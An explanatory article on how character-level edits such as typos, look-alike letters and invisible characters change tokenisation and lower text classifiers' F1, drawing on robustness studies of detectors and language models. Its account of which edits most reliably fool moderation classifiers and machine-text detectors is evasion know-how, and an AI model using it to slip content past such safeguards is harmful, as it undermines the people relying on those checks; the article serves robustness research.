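# Why small text changes that people read past can sharply lower a classifier's F1 score

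## What a text classifier receives and what its F1 score measures

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into a few fixed categories, such as spam and not spam, offensive and harmless, or praise and complaint. Websites run classifiers on more posts and comments than any staff could read. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained first on a large amount of ordinary text and then on a smaller set of examples that people had labelled.

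Small spelling changes affect text classifiers more than they affect readers. A reader who sees "w3ather" in a message about a picnic will usually take it for "weather", although some edits are harder to read than others. A classifier may also cope with one such word. When most of the words in a message are altered this way, errors can multiply, and the F1 score, which researchers often use to grade classifiers, can drop sharply. Such an edit is called a *perturbation*, a change to the characters of a text that should preserve its meaning and therefore its correct label. How far F1 drops depends partly on what the classifier receives in place of letters and partly on how wrong labels enter the F1 calculation.

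### From characters to a label

Hugging Face's online lesson *Behind the pipeline* shows how a small sentiment classifier processes the message "I hate this so much!" A program called the *tokeniser* first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are units from a fixed list, and replaces each with its number on that list. The message becomes eight numbers: 101, 1045, 5223, 2023, 2061, 2172, 999 and 102. The first and last are markers that the tokeniser adds, and the other six stand for the five words and the exclamation mark. "Hate" becomes 5223, which contains no information about the word's spelling. The tokeniser splits a word that isn't on the list into several shorter tokens, so changing one character can replace a word's single number with several.

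The model then looks up a vector, a row of numbers learned in training, for each token. BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced at Google (*BERT*, 2018), has a list of 30,000 tokens, and its base version gives each one 768 numbers. It adds a second vector that marks the token's position. Apart from position, the vector for "bank" is at this point the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

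That changes in the next stage, which the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes in detail. Each layer of the network compares every token with every other, gives each pair a weight, and rebuilds each token's vector as a weighted mixture. Base BERT has twelve such layers. After them, the two "banks" have different vectors because each has been mixed with the words around it. An altered word's vector can improve in the same way if the surrounding words are informative, but the altered word can also make their vectors worse.

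For the label, BERT uses the final vector at the opening marker, which stands for the whole message. The *classifier head* multiplies this vector, *h*, by a table of learned weights, *W*, and a function named softmax turns the resulting raw scores into probabilities:

label probabilities = softmax(*hW*)

In the Hugging Face example, the raw scores are 4.17 for "negative" and −3.35 for "positive", which become 99.95% and 0.05%. The classifier picks the label with the larger score. An edit that shrank the gap between the raw scores from 7.5 to 1 would therefore not change the label or any metric computed from labels, but an edit that made the "positive" score even slightly larger than the "negative" one would count as a full error.

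BERT's first round of training affects what it can do with a damaged word. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a blank marker and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. The training therefore consisted largely of filling gaps in otherwise intact sentences. Random wrong tokens took up only about 1.5% of positions, so a message with most of its words misspelled is very different from the text used in this training.

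### Encoders and decoders

BERT is an *encoder*, which means the vector at each word can depend on the words to its left and right. With a classifier head on top, it is an *encoder classifier*. Chat models such as GPT are *decoders*, which produce text one token at a time, and a user gets a label from one by asking for it in a prompt. In a decoder, the vector at each word can depend only on that word and the ones before it. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the decoder sets the comparison score for every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. The vector at the position where the decoder writes its answer can still depend on the whole message, but the vector at a garbled second word cannot depend on the fifteenth word. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) warns for this reason against comparing the two designs without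 controlling for a word's place in the sentence. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) measured a related effect in multiple-choice questions. When answer options came before a passage, their vectors could not depend on it, and repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2% on average. That experiment did not alter any spelling, so it supports only the general mechanism.

Encoders are older and usually much smaller than the decoders behind chat products, but they remain competitive at classification. In *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the two on six difficult datasets, and fine-tuned BERT-like models often did better. However, *Advancing Single and Multi-task Text Classification through Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) found that the decoder Llama3-70B, which is about two hundred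 times larger than the encoder RoBERTa-large, beat it when both were fully trained on the task. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) made a cleaner comparison by training both designs on the same data with the same recipe. Its 400-million-parameter encoder beat a billion-parameter decoder on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while the decoder did better on tasks that require writing text.

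### What F1 counts

Suppose a classifier looks for offensive messages. Its *precision* is the share of flagged messages that really are offensive. Its *recall* is the share of offensive messages that it flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower value: precision of 1.0 with recall of 0.1 gives an F1 of 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.55. In terms of counts, as Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, write it,

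F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

*Macro-F1* applies the formula to each class in turn, so that "harmless" also gets an F1 of its own, and averages the results.

In an invented collection of 1,000 messages, 200 are offensive. The classifier has 180 hits, 20 misses and 20 false alarms, and it correctly passes the other 780 messages. Precision and recall are both 180/200, so F1 is 0.90. Accuracy, the share of all messages with the right label, is 96%. Someone then alters only the offensive messages, and the hits drop to 100. The table shows that case and two variations on it.

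| Altered messages | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correctly passed | F1 | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 20 | 20 | 780 | 0.90 | 96% | 0.94 |
| Offensive only | 100 | 100 | 20 | 780 | 0.625 | 88% | 0.78 |
| Harmless only, with 80 new false alarms | 180 | 20 | 100 | 700 | 0.75 | 88% | 0.84 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 | 700 | 0.50 | 80% | 0.69 |

Altering the offensive messages lowers recall from 0.90 to 0.50 but accuracy by only eight points, because the classifier still labels 780 unaltered harmless messages correctly, and these make up most of the collection. F1 doesn't count them, so the 80 lost hits lower it more. If the classifier missed every offensive message, its accuracy would still be 78%, but its F1 would be zero. Collot and colleagues give a similar case from their work at Meta, in which a classifier that found 40 of 200 violations among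 1,000 items, with no false alarms, had an accuracy of 84%. Macro-F1 falls less than F1 because half of it comes from the harmless class, whose F1 falls only from 0.975 to 0.93.

Two different scores are called macro-F1. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, points out that some papers average precision and recall over the classes, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. In the invented case, this gives 0.79 instead of 0.78 after the edits, which hardly matters, but the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5.

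### What else moves the score

The second and third rows of figures for altered messages in the table each have 80 more errors than the first. Accuracy falls by the same amount in both, but F1 drops by 0.275 when the extra errors are lost hits and by 0.15 when they are false alarms. Lost hits lower F1 more because they reduce the numerator of the fraction, while false alarms only increase the denominator.

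Edits to harmless messages don't always cause false alarms. If a classifier tends to label any garbled text as harmless, garbling harmless messages adds no false alarms and may even remove a few. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors of machine-written text and found that edits increased false alarms in some but not in others. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of unaltered human documents, then inserted invisible characters into both human and machine texts. One detector, which scores how predictable a text is to a language model, then flagged 98% of the human documents. A trained classifier based on RoBERTa flagged practically none of the human documents and none of the machine-written ones.

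A test that alters only one class can completely miss the harm an edit does to a detector. Shill and Nandi report AUROC rather than F1. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one. For the predictability detector, it was 0.75 on clean text. With invisible characters in the machine texts only, it rose to nearly 1.00, as if the edit had helped. With the characters in both classes, it was 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

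F1 also depends directly on the share of messages altered. In the invented collection, altering every offensive message brought F1 down to 0.625. If only a quarter of them are altered, with edits of the same strength, the classifier loses about 20 hits instead of 80 and F1 is 0.84. If a tenth are altered, F1 is 0.88. The classifier is equally fragile in all of these tests. In *Camouflage Is All You Need*, Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2024) varied this share separately, using test sets in which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the messages were edited, and measured macro-F1.

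How far F1 falls also depends on the share of offensive messages in the original dataset. Consider the same classifier rates as before, with edits cutting recall from 0.90 to 0.50, and the same 800 harmless messages. With 800 offensive messages, F1 falls from 0.94 to 0.66 and accuracy from 94% to 74%. With 40, F1 falls from 0.75 to 0.50, but accuracy only from 97% to 95%. Macro-F1 also depends on the class shares, as Opitz shows, despite its reputation for treating classes equally. The plain average of the two classes' recalls does not, and falls from 0.94 to 0.74 in both cases. F1 drops from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable unless the class shares are similar.

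### Kinds of edit, and how much of each

Experiments on altered text use a fairly small set of edits. Applied to the word "weather", they look like this:

| Kind of edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Typo | weathr |
| Swapped letters | waether |
| Digit for letter | w3ather |
| Look-alike letter from another alphabet | weаther (the "a" is Cyrillic) |
| Inserted punctuation | wea-ther |
| Invisible character | weather (with a character of zero width after the "a") |

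It is hard to judge by looking at a text how much an edit has changed the underlying string. Shill and Nandi compared altered texts with their originals by the three-character sequences they had in common, on a scale where 1 means no difference. Texts full of invisible characters looked the same as the originals but scored 0.000. Texts with look-alike letters scored 0.118. Misspelled texts, whose edits a reader could notice, scored 0.991 because so little of each text had changed. Comparing the results for "misspelling" and "invisible characters" in that collection therefore compares amounts of change at least as much as kinds of change.

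Dose, or *severity*, has two parts. *Coverage* is the share of words in a text that are altered, and *intensity* is how much each altered word is changed. "The w-3-a-t-h-3-r in the garden is lovely today" has low coverage, one word in eight, and high intensity. "Teh waether ni hte gadren si lovley tdoay" has full coverage, with a single swap per word. Huertas-García and colleagues altered either 15% or 65% of the words, at each of three levels of difficulty. The lowest level mostly replaces letters with similar symbols, while the higher levels add punctuation, foreign letters and reordered syllables. Because the levels differ in the kind of edit as well as its intensity, comparing coverage within a level is easier to interpret than comparing levels.

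The effect of the edits also depends on which words they change. A *random edit* can fall anywhere, while a *targeted edit* is made where it is likely to change the classifier's output most. Huertas-García and colleagues used targeting in a loose sense, choosing keywords by their importance to the meaning of the text without consulting the classifier. For comparison, they also ran AugLy, a Meta software library that edits text at random places. The effects of targeting and coverage are easy to confuse in the results. Suppose a message has two words, either of which is enough for the right label, and an edit makes a word useless to the classifier. Random edits make both words useless about 2% of the time at 15% coverage and about 42% of the time at 65% coverage. An editor who knows the two words can make both useless every time without changing the rest of the message.

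High coverage also damages the *context*, meaning the other words of the same text, not earlier messages or the writer's history. In "the w3ather in the garden is lovely today", an encoder can draw on the seven intact words around the altered one. In the version with eight swaps, it has no intact words to draw on. Raising coverage therefore both breaks more words and removes the context that might have made up for them, so an experiment that varies coverage alone cannot separate the two effects.

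## How one changed character alters the tokens

In normal use, a tokeniser always turns the same string into the same tokens. Anyone with the list of tokens and the splitting rules can therefore work out how a misspelling changes a classifier's input without running the classifier. Three sets of rules are common. BERT uses WordPiece, the GPT models use byte-pair encoding, and XLNet uses a unigram model. All three usually keep a frequent word whole and split a rare one into several pieces, but they can split the same misspelled word in different places.

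### Three ways to cut a word

The traces below use an invented list of tokens. Besides all lower-case letters, digits and common punctuation marks, the part of the list that matters for the word "weathering" has twelve longer pieces:

| Piece | Merge that builds it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| in | 1: i + n | 0.02 |
| ing | 2: in + g | 0.02 |
| th | 3: t + h | 0.01 |
| er | 4: e + r | 0.02 |
| ther | 5: th + er | 0.002 |
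| ea | 6: e + a | 0.005 |
| wea | 7: w + ea | 0.0005 |
| weather | 8: wea + ther | 0.001 |
| wa | 9: w + a | 0.002 |
| eth | 10: e + th | 0.002 |
| eri | 11: er + i | 0.001 |
| ng | 12: n + g | 0.001 |

WordPiece uses only the first column. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. Working from the left, the tokeniser finds the longest piece on the list that matches the beginning of the word, cuts it off, and repeats this with the rest until nothing is left. For "weathering", the longest match is "weather". That leaves "ing", which is also on the list, so the word becomes two tokens. BERT marks every piece that continues a word with two hash signs, so "ing" inside a word is a different token from "ing" at the start of one. The traces here leave out these marks and let any piece occur anywhere in a word.

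*Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted byte-pair encoding, a data compression method, to split words into smaller units. To learn the merges, a program breaks a large text into letters, then repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into one symbol. To split a new word, the tokeniser breaks it into letters and applies the merges in the order the program learned them. In the paper's toy example, the program learns from four words: low, lowest, newer and wider. Its merges include l + o, lo + w, and e + a final r. These are enough to split "lower", which wasn't among the four words, into "low" and "er".

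With the invented list, "weathering" starts as ten letters. Merges 1 and 2 build "ing", merges 3 to 5 build "ther", merges 6 and 7 build "wea", and merge 8 joins "wea" to "ther". The last four merges don't apply, so the result is again "weather" and "ing".

*Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) introduced the unigram model, which gives each piece a probability. The tokeniser multiplies the probabilities of the pieces in each possible split and picks the split with the highest product. Splitting "weathering" into "weather" and "ing" gives 0.001 × 0.02, or 0.00002. Splitting it into "wea", "ther" and "ing" gives a product a thousand times smaller. Each extra piece multiplies the product by another small number, so the tokeniser usually picks a split with few pieces.

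Kudo also describes an exception to deterministic splitting. While training translation systems, he randomly chose a different split of the same sentence each time, so that the systems would learn to cope with unusual splits. These could cause trouble because the same text can produce mostly different numbers. "Hello World" becomes 13586, 137 and 255 when split as Hell, o, World, but 320, 7363 and 255 when split as H, ello, World.

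### Four spellings of one word

The table shows how each procedure splits "weathering" and three misspellings of it into tokens. In the unigram model, each single character has a probability of 0.01.

| Spelling | WordPiece | Byte-pair encoding | Unigram model |
|---|---|---|---|
| weathering | weather · ing | weather · ing | weather · ing |
| waethering (early swap) | wa · eth · eri · ng | wa · e · ther · ing | wa · eth · er · ing |
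| weathernig (late swap) | weather · n · i · g | weather · n · i · g | weather · n · i · g |
| w3athering (digit for letter) | w · 3 · a · ther · ing | w · 3 · a · ther · ing | w · 3 · a · ther · ing |

The early swap does the most damage in WordPiece. Each search begins where the last match ended, so one early change can shift every later cut. The longest match at the start is now "wa", so the next search begins at "ethering" and finds "eth", which includes the first two letters of "ther". The search after that begins at "ering" and finds "eri", which includes the first letter of "ing". The misspelled word still ends in "ing", but "ing" is no longer one of its tokens because no search begins at its first letter.

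In byte-pair encoding, the same swap leaves "ing" and "ther" in place, because the merges that build them don't depend on the start of the word. But merge 6 can't build "ea", because the a now comes before the e. Without "ea", merge 7 can't build "wea", and without "wea", merge 8 can't build "weather", even though "ther" is available. Merge 9 then joins the w and the a.

The unigram model compares whole splits. For "waethering", its top split is twice as probable as the one from byte-pair encoding and 400 times as probable as the one from WordPiece. All three procedures produce four tokens, but the only token they share is "wa".

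The late swap leaves "weather" intact only because "weathering" is normally two tokens, and WordPiece has already cut off the first before it reaches the swapped letters. Many common words are a single token, and a late edit to one of these can be as damaging as an early one. "Weathre" no longer matches "weather", so WordPiece falls back on "wea" and continues with "th", "r" and "e". *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) reports both outcomes with BERT's own vocabulary. "Inspird" becomes "ins", "pi" and "rd", while "robustnesss" keeps "robust" and "ness" and only gains an "s". The damage depends less on how late the edit comes in the word than on whether it falls inside a long piece.

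"W3athering" has the most tokens of the four spellings, but in WordPiece it damages the end of the word less than the early swap does. After matching "w", "3" and "a", WordPiece happens to start its next search at the t of "ther", so it still finds "ther" and "ing". This recovery depends on which pieces are on its list. If "ath" were on the list, WordPiece would match it instead of "a" and lose "ther" as well.

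Byte-pair encoding creates some pieces only as steps towards longer ones. Sennrich and colleagues mention "safeguar", which their merges always turned into "safeguard" in the training text. If a writer drops the final d, the tokeniser produces a symbol that the model never received in training. Sennrich and colleagues found no such case in their test data, but they suggest undoing merges until only known symbols remain.

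A misspelling can also be on the list. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokSuite* that "teh" is more likely to get its own token if a program builds its list from web text, where the misspelling is frequent, than from carefully edited text. If it has its own token, "teh" isn't split, and the model can learn from thousands of examples that people use it like "the".

### Edits that never reach the model

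Many tokenisers first rewrite a text's characters in a standard form, a step called *normalisation*, which removes some edits. Hugging Face's (2018) tokeniser code for "uncased" BERT, the version that ignores capital letters, deletes control characters, turns tabs, line breaks and other whitespace into ordinary spaces, and changes capitals to lower case. It then splits each accented letter into a plain letter and an accent, and deletes the accent.

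"Weáther" therefore becomes "weather" before WordPiece begins, and the classifier receives the same numbers as for the correct spelling, so an edit like this can't change the label. The accents on é, ñ, ü and ç also disappear. The strokes in ø and ł stay, because Unicode, the standard that gives every character its number, doesn't treat them as separate marks. The cased version of BERT keeps capitals and accents by default, so the same edit does change that model's input.

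The zero-width space, an invisible character, doesn't reach BERT either. Google's original code removes control characters, and it counts Unicode's "format" characters among them. These include the zero-width space and the invisible characters that join or separate letters in some scripts. Other tokenisers pass such characters on. The invisible characters that Shill and Nandi inserted drastically changed the scores of some of their detectors, so at least some of the characters must have survived those detectors' tokenisers.

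A model needs its input normalised in the same way as its training text. Apache OpenNLP's *Package opennlp.tools.tokenize*, which documents a Java version of BERT's tokeniser, warns that without normalisation, an uncased model receives every capitalised word as an unknown token.

Other tokenisers use milder or stronger forms of normalisation. A mild form called NFC, described in Hugging Face's *Normalizers*, turns an e followed by a separate accent into the single character é. This makes two encodings of the same letter identical but keeps the accent. A stronger form, NFKC, also replaces styled characters, such as circled letters, with plain ones. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen language models that differed only in their tokenisers. On text in styled characters, the model whose tokeniser applies NFKC lost 11% of its accuracy, while the average loss was 53%. But normalisation also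 removes real distinctions. Uncased BERT's tokeniser produces the same tokens for "résumé" and "resume", and a model whose tokeniser applies NFKC can neither receive nor produce styled text.

None of these forms turns the Cyrillic "а" into the Latin "a". The two letters look alike, but Unicode treats them as different letters and not as variants of one.

### Characters that are not on the list

A tokeniser can represent any string, in the worst case letter by letter, if its list contains every character that can occur. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) states this formally. The invented list has no Cyrillic letters, so "weаthering" with a Cyrillic "а" tests what happens when a character is missing.

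WordPiece splits off "w" and "e", reaches the Cyrillic letter, and finds no match. It then discards those pieces and replaces the entire word, including the intact "thering", with a single *unknown token*. Every word that fails this way gets the same token, so the model receives no information about its spelling, whereas fragments would preserve some.

Deleting an ordinary letter can cause the same failure as a foreign character. In an example from Song and colleagues, the list includes "a" for the start of a word and "b", "c" and "dz" for later positions, so the string "abcdz" becomes "a", "b", "c" and "dz". If someone deletes the final "z", the whole string becomes unknown because the list has no piece that matches the remaining "d". Real lists contain the ordinary letters both as beginnings and as continuations of words, so plain typos in English rarely make a word unknown.

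Byte-pair encoding loses less of the word. It splits "weаthering" into "w", "e", an unknown token for the Cyrillic letter, "ther" and "ing". Many newer tokenisers avoid the unknown token by using *byte fallback*. Computers store every character as one or more bytes, each with one of 256 values, and these tokenisers have a token for each value. The Cyrillic "а" is stored as the bytes 208 and 176, so it becomes two tokens and the word has six. The model can in principle learn which letter the two bytes stand for.

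Some models split text into single bytes. ByT5, a Google model, has a vocabulary of 259 tokens and splits "weathering" into ten. Replacing the first e with a 3 changes one of the ten tokens, and swapping two letters changes two. The token boundaries can't shift, because every byte is already separate. The drawback is longer input, since even a common word takes as many tokens as it has letters.

### Edits to spaces and punctuation

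So far, every edit has changed the tokens of only one word, because BERT's tokeniser splits the text at spaces and around punctuation marks before WordPiece cuts each word separately. Song and colleagues give the example of "john johanson's", which becomes "john", "johan", "son", an apostrophe and "s". Misspelling "johanson" therefore doesn't change the token for "john". The merges of Sennrich and colleagues don't cross word boundaries either.

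An edit to a word boundary can therefore change the tokens of two words at once, which an edit to a single letter can't. With the invented list, "in weathering" splits into "in", "weather" and "ing". If the space moves one letter to the right, "inw eathering" splits into "in", "w", "ea", "ther" and "ing". Altıntaş and colleagues show the same effect with a spacing error in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"). Multilingual BERT's tokeniser split the result into "gün", "s", "ay" and "ısı", so the "s" of the second word became part of the first.

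BERT's tokeniser treats each punctuation mark as a separate word, so inserting a hyphen to make "wea-thering" produces three words and four tokens: "wea", the hyphen, "ther" and "ing". The letters are all still correct and in order, but "weather" can't be one of the tokens because no token can extend across the hyphen.

In many newer tokenisers, the space before a word is part of its token. Altıntaş and colleagues note that "hello" often has one token with a space before it and another without. Deleting a space can therefore change a word's token even when its letters stay the same. Extra spaces also change the tokens in some tokenisers, but BERT's tokeniser removes them when it splits the text.

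The rule that an edit changes only the tokens of its own word also depends on having spaces to split at. BERT's tokeniser puts a space on each side of every Chinese character, so a wrong character changes only its own token. But Kudo trained his tokenisers for Chinese and Japanese on almost unsegmented sentences. A token could then span the end of one word and the start of the next, so a single edit could change how the neighbouring word is split.

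### Why the harm spreads beyond the word

A token's vector reflects all the text in which the token occurred during training. The pieces "wa", "eth", "eri" and "ng" occur in many words unrelated to weather. *Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020) makes this point with two typos split by BERT's tokenizer. "Natuee" (for "nature") becomes "nat", "ue" and "e", and "rathee" (for "rather") becomes "rat" and "hee".

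Splitting a word isn't harmful in itself. BERT's tokeniser also splits the correctly spelled "communicates" into "communicate" and "s", and Kumar and colleagues accept that the two vectors together approximate the word well. They argue that "nat", "ue" and "e" can't do the same for "nature", partly because "nat" on its own means a supporter of national independence. This is plausible, but the dictionary meaning is weak evidence, because the vector for "nat" depends on every word that the tokeniser begins with that piece. BERT's layers also combine the vectors in learned ways rather than just adding them up, and they may have learned to recognise some misspellings from their fragments. The trace shows that the model no longer receives the vector for "nature", but the model may still be able to reconstruct the word.

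The fragments also affect the rest of the message through *attention*, the weighted mixing of token vectors in each layer. The weights must add up to 1. Take the message "the weather is lovely", with one token per word, and suppose for simplicity that every token gets the same weight. "Lovely" then makes up 25% of each mixture. If someone writes "l0vely" and the tokeniser cuts it into four pieces, the message has seven tokens. The fragments then make up 57% of each mixture, and the share of the three intact words falls from 75% to 43%. In an actual model the weights are unequal, and a model that has learned to give such fragments little weight will be less affected, but the weights for the intact words still depend on the fragments.

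After the first layer of an encoder, the vector for "weather" in this message therefore differs from the one in the unaltered message, although the token is the same. Each later layer mixes the altered vectors again, up to the vector that decides the label. The same mixing can also help the model recover the meaning of "lovely" from the fragments of "l0vely". Which effect is stronger depends on the model's learned weights and on how many intact words are left.

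Extra tokens also lengthen the input. Three additional tokens early in a message move every later word three positions to the right, which changes those words' position vectors. This probably matters little by itself, because the model was trained on most words in many positions. The length limit can matter more, since the versions of BERT in Hugging Face's code accept at most 512 tokens. A 400-word review with an average of 1.2 tokens per word has 480 tokens and fits. If misspellings raise the average to 2, the review has 800 tokens, and a classifier that cuts off the excess never receives about the last third of the text, including any correctly spelled words there.

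### From changed tokens to a changed label

An edit that leaves the tokens unchanged, like the accent in "weáther", can't change the label. If the tokens do change, a trace of them can't show whether the label will too, because that depends on how far the edit shifts the classifier's raw scores.

Counting the extra tokens doesn't settle this either. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), which describes an IBM software library for altering text, lists multiple-choice questions that language models answered correctly before a small edit and incorrectly after it. Another model had judged that each edit preserved the meaning. Some edits doubled a space, which lengthened the sequence of tokens. Others replaced a word with one that people often confuse with it, and the answer became wrong even though the number of tokens stayed the same. These word replacements changed about fifty of each model's answers but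 barely changed its overall accuracy, because roughly as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

The label also depends on the classifier that receives the tokens. Two classifiers built on the same version of BERT receive the same five tokens for "w3athering" but can still label the message differently, because they have learned different weights from different training examples.

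## Experiments that separate broken tokens from changed spelling

An ordinary typo changes both a word's letters and its tokens, so either change could cause a classifier to mislabel the message. Researchers can separate the two because a tokeniser's list of tokens usually allows many splits of the same word. For example, a model could receive "weathering" as ten single letters instead of as "weather" and "ing". Researchers can bypass the tokeniser's rules and feed the model one of these unusual splits, which changes the tokens but not the spelling.

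### Correct letters, unusual tokens

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, did this with three chat models on 20 tests, mostly of general knowledge and reasoning. In one condition, they picked a random split from all those finer than the normal one. In the other, they made every character a separate token. None of the models had been trained on such splits. The table gives the share of its normal performance that each model kept, averaged over the tests.

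| Model | Random split | One character per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The three models are almost the same size, so size doesn't explain the differences. The models that did better on normal tokens also kept more of their performance, although three models are too few to establish a rule. Zheng and colleagues also split text more finely by skipping some of the tokeniser's merges at random. Average performance generally fell further as the number of tokens rose above the normal number for the same text.

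In a few tasks, splitting the text into unusual tokens improved accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B picked the right description of a piece of code 68.6% of the time with normal tokens and 82.9% with one character per token. On sums with ten-digit numbers, its accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were grouped in threes from the right, as people write them, instead of from the left. Zheng and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected single letters and digits to matter, so the gains aren't typical.

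Model size matters a great deal in a similar experiment on mathematics. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, used GSM8K, a set of word problems at primary-school level. The paper's revised version of February 2026 gives these results for clean problems:

| Model | Normal tokens | One character per token | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
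| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.6% | 91.5% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9% | 86.4% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% | 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 69.6% | 13.2 |

The largest Qwen model lost hardly any of its correct answers, while the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, lost about three fifths. The smaller model may have lost some of these because the problems were already hard for it. It got two in five wrong even with normal tokens, and a little extra difficulty can make a model fail a problem it could barely solve.

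Zheng and colleagues suggest that models can handle tokens unlike those in their training because they process broken words as if they were misspelled. They gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of words, one misspelled but with normal tokens and the other spelled correctly but with unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelled. The chat version got 55.8% right and the base version, which has not been trained to follow instructions, got 48.2%. Guessing would give 50%. But when asked to repeat a single broken word and correct any typos, both versions produced the right word more than 90% of the time.

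A model would also score close to chance if it treated neither word as misspelled. The text that base models write is better evidence that they treat split words as misspelled. When a correctly spelled question was split into single characters, one answer began "I aam glade tio hear", as if it continued a badly spelled document. Tokenisers usually split a common word into many small pieces only when it is misspelled, so models may have learned to handle fragments from the typos in their training text.

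The garbled answers disappeared when Zheng and colleagues trained a base model on pairs of requests and answers, as long as a template marked where the request ended. With the template, 79% of the words in the model's output were on a list of common English words, compared with 7% without it. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B recognised broken words almost as well as the chat version, so the two seem to differ in what they write rather than in how well they identify the words. A classifier that only outputs a label wouldn't have this particular problem.

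### Changed letters

Zhuo and colleagues also altered the spelling of the same maths problems. Their typos are much more severe than ordinary typing mistakes. In each chosen word, they delete one letter, replace another, swap two neighbours and insert a random letter, which can turn "world" into "w0adl". In a second condition, they shuffle all the letters of a word. They make both kinds of edit only in words of at least three letters, so the numbers in the problems stay intact. In a third condition, they leave the letters in place and insert extra characters between them. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B with its extended "thinking" mode switched off.

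| Input | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Clean text, normal tokens | 94.1% |
| Clean text, each word cut at a random point before tokenising | 93.5% |
| Clean text, one character per token | 91.4% |
| Letters shuffled in 30% of words | 71.6% |
| Letters shuffled in all words | 40.7% |
| Typos in 30% of words | 48.2% |
| Typos in all words | 1.1% |
| An invisible character after every character | 43.4% |
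| The letter "A" after every character | 3.2% |

Breaking up every word in a clean problem lowered this model's score by less than 3 points, but typos in fewer than a third of the words lowered it by 46. So for a large model, fragmentation alone explains very little of the harm from typos.

Comparing shuffling with typos suggests that losing letters does more harm than breaking up tokens. Both edits produce tokens that have little to do with the original word, but a shuffled word still contains all its letters. Qwen3-30B solved 40.7% of the problems when every word was shuffled and almost none when every word had typos. When Zhuo and colleagues tested the four typo operations separately, deletion did the most harm and insertion the least, which is consistent with this explanation. None of the four lowered performance by more than 40% on its own, so these results are better evidence about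 heavily garbled words than about a single swapped pair of letters.

Most people would also struggle with a text full of words like "w0adl". The invisible characters are closer to an edit that people read past, because the text looks the same. Adding them removed no letters, but the model still got fewer than half as many answers right.

The tokens matter much more once the letters have changed. Zhuo and colleagues found this when they replaced the invisible characters with a visible "A". When they added one "A" after every character, which turns "world" into "wAoArAlAdA", the model got only 3.2% of answers right. Adding two did less harm, despite twice as much noise, because the tokeniser often merged a single "A" with the letter next to it into one token. When they forced every character to be a separate token, the anomaly disappeared. The model received the same string both times, so the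 difference must come from the tokens.

This is probably because a model can give an "A" little weight in attention when it is a separate token, but not when the token also contains a letter of the word. Zhuo and colleagues found attention heads (parts of a layer that each compute their own weights) that gave most of their weight to the original characters and little to the inserted ones. The harms from changed letters and changed tokens don't simply add up. Unusual tokens do little harm to a large model's performance if the spelling is intact, but they can determine whether it still performs well once letters have been changed.

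Accuracy was higher when the noise was predictable. It was 67.1% when Zhuo and colleagues used a single kind of invisible character and 2.2% when they drew the characters from 256 kinds.

Inserted characters also did more harm in longer texts. Zhuo and colleagues put an irrelevant story before each maths problem and lengthened it in three steps. In clean text, the story made almost no difference. With an invisible character after every character of both story and problem, accuracy fell from 43.4% without the story to 37.0%, 28.9% and 5.2% as the story got longer. The model's internal vectors for the altered and clean text also became less similar as the text went on. If the same happens in classifiers, a long post with invisible characters throughout could be harder to label than a short one with the same density of edits.

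Typos and shuffled letters mostly didn't have this effect. When 30% of the words had typos, adding the story raised accuracy from 48.2% to about 60%, and it isn't obvious why. But when the letters in every word were shuffled, adding even the shortest story lowered accuracy from 40.7% to 1.4%, which contradicts the paper's general claim that longer text does no harm to shuffled problems.

### Asking for a clean copy first

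If a model can recover the original words, it might do better by writing them out before solving the problem. With one invisible character after every character, Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% of the problems when the prompt didn't mention the noise. Accuracy rose to 66.0% when the prompt told the model to remove the meaningless characters first, and to 78.8% with a worked example. With three invisible characters after every character, even the worked example raised accuracy only from 2.6% to 8.5%.

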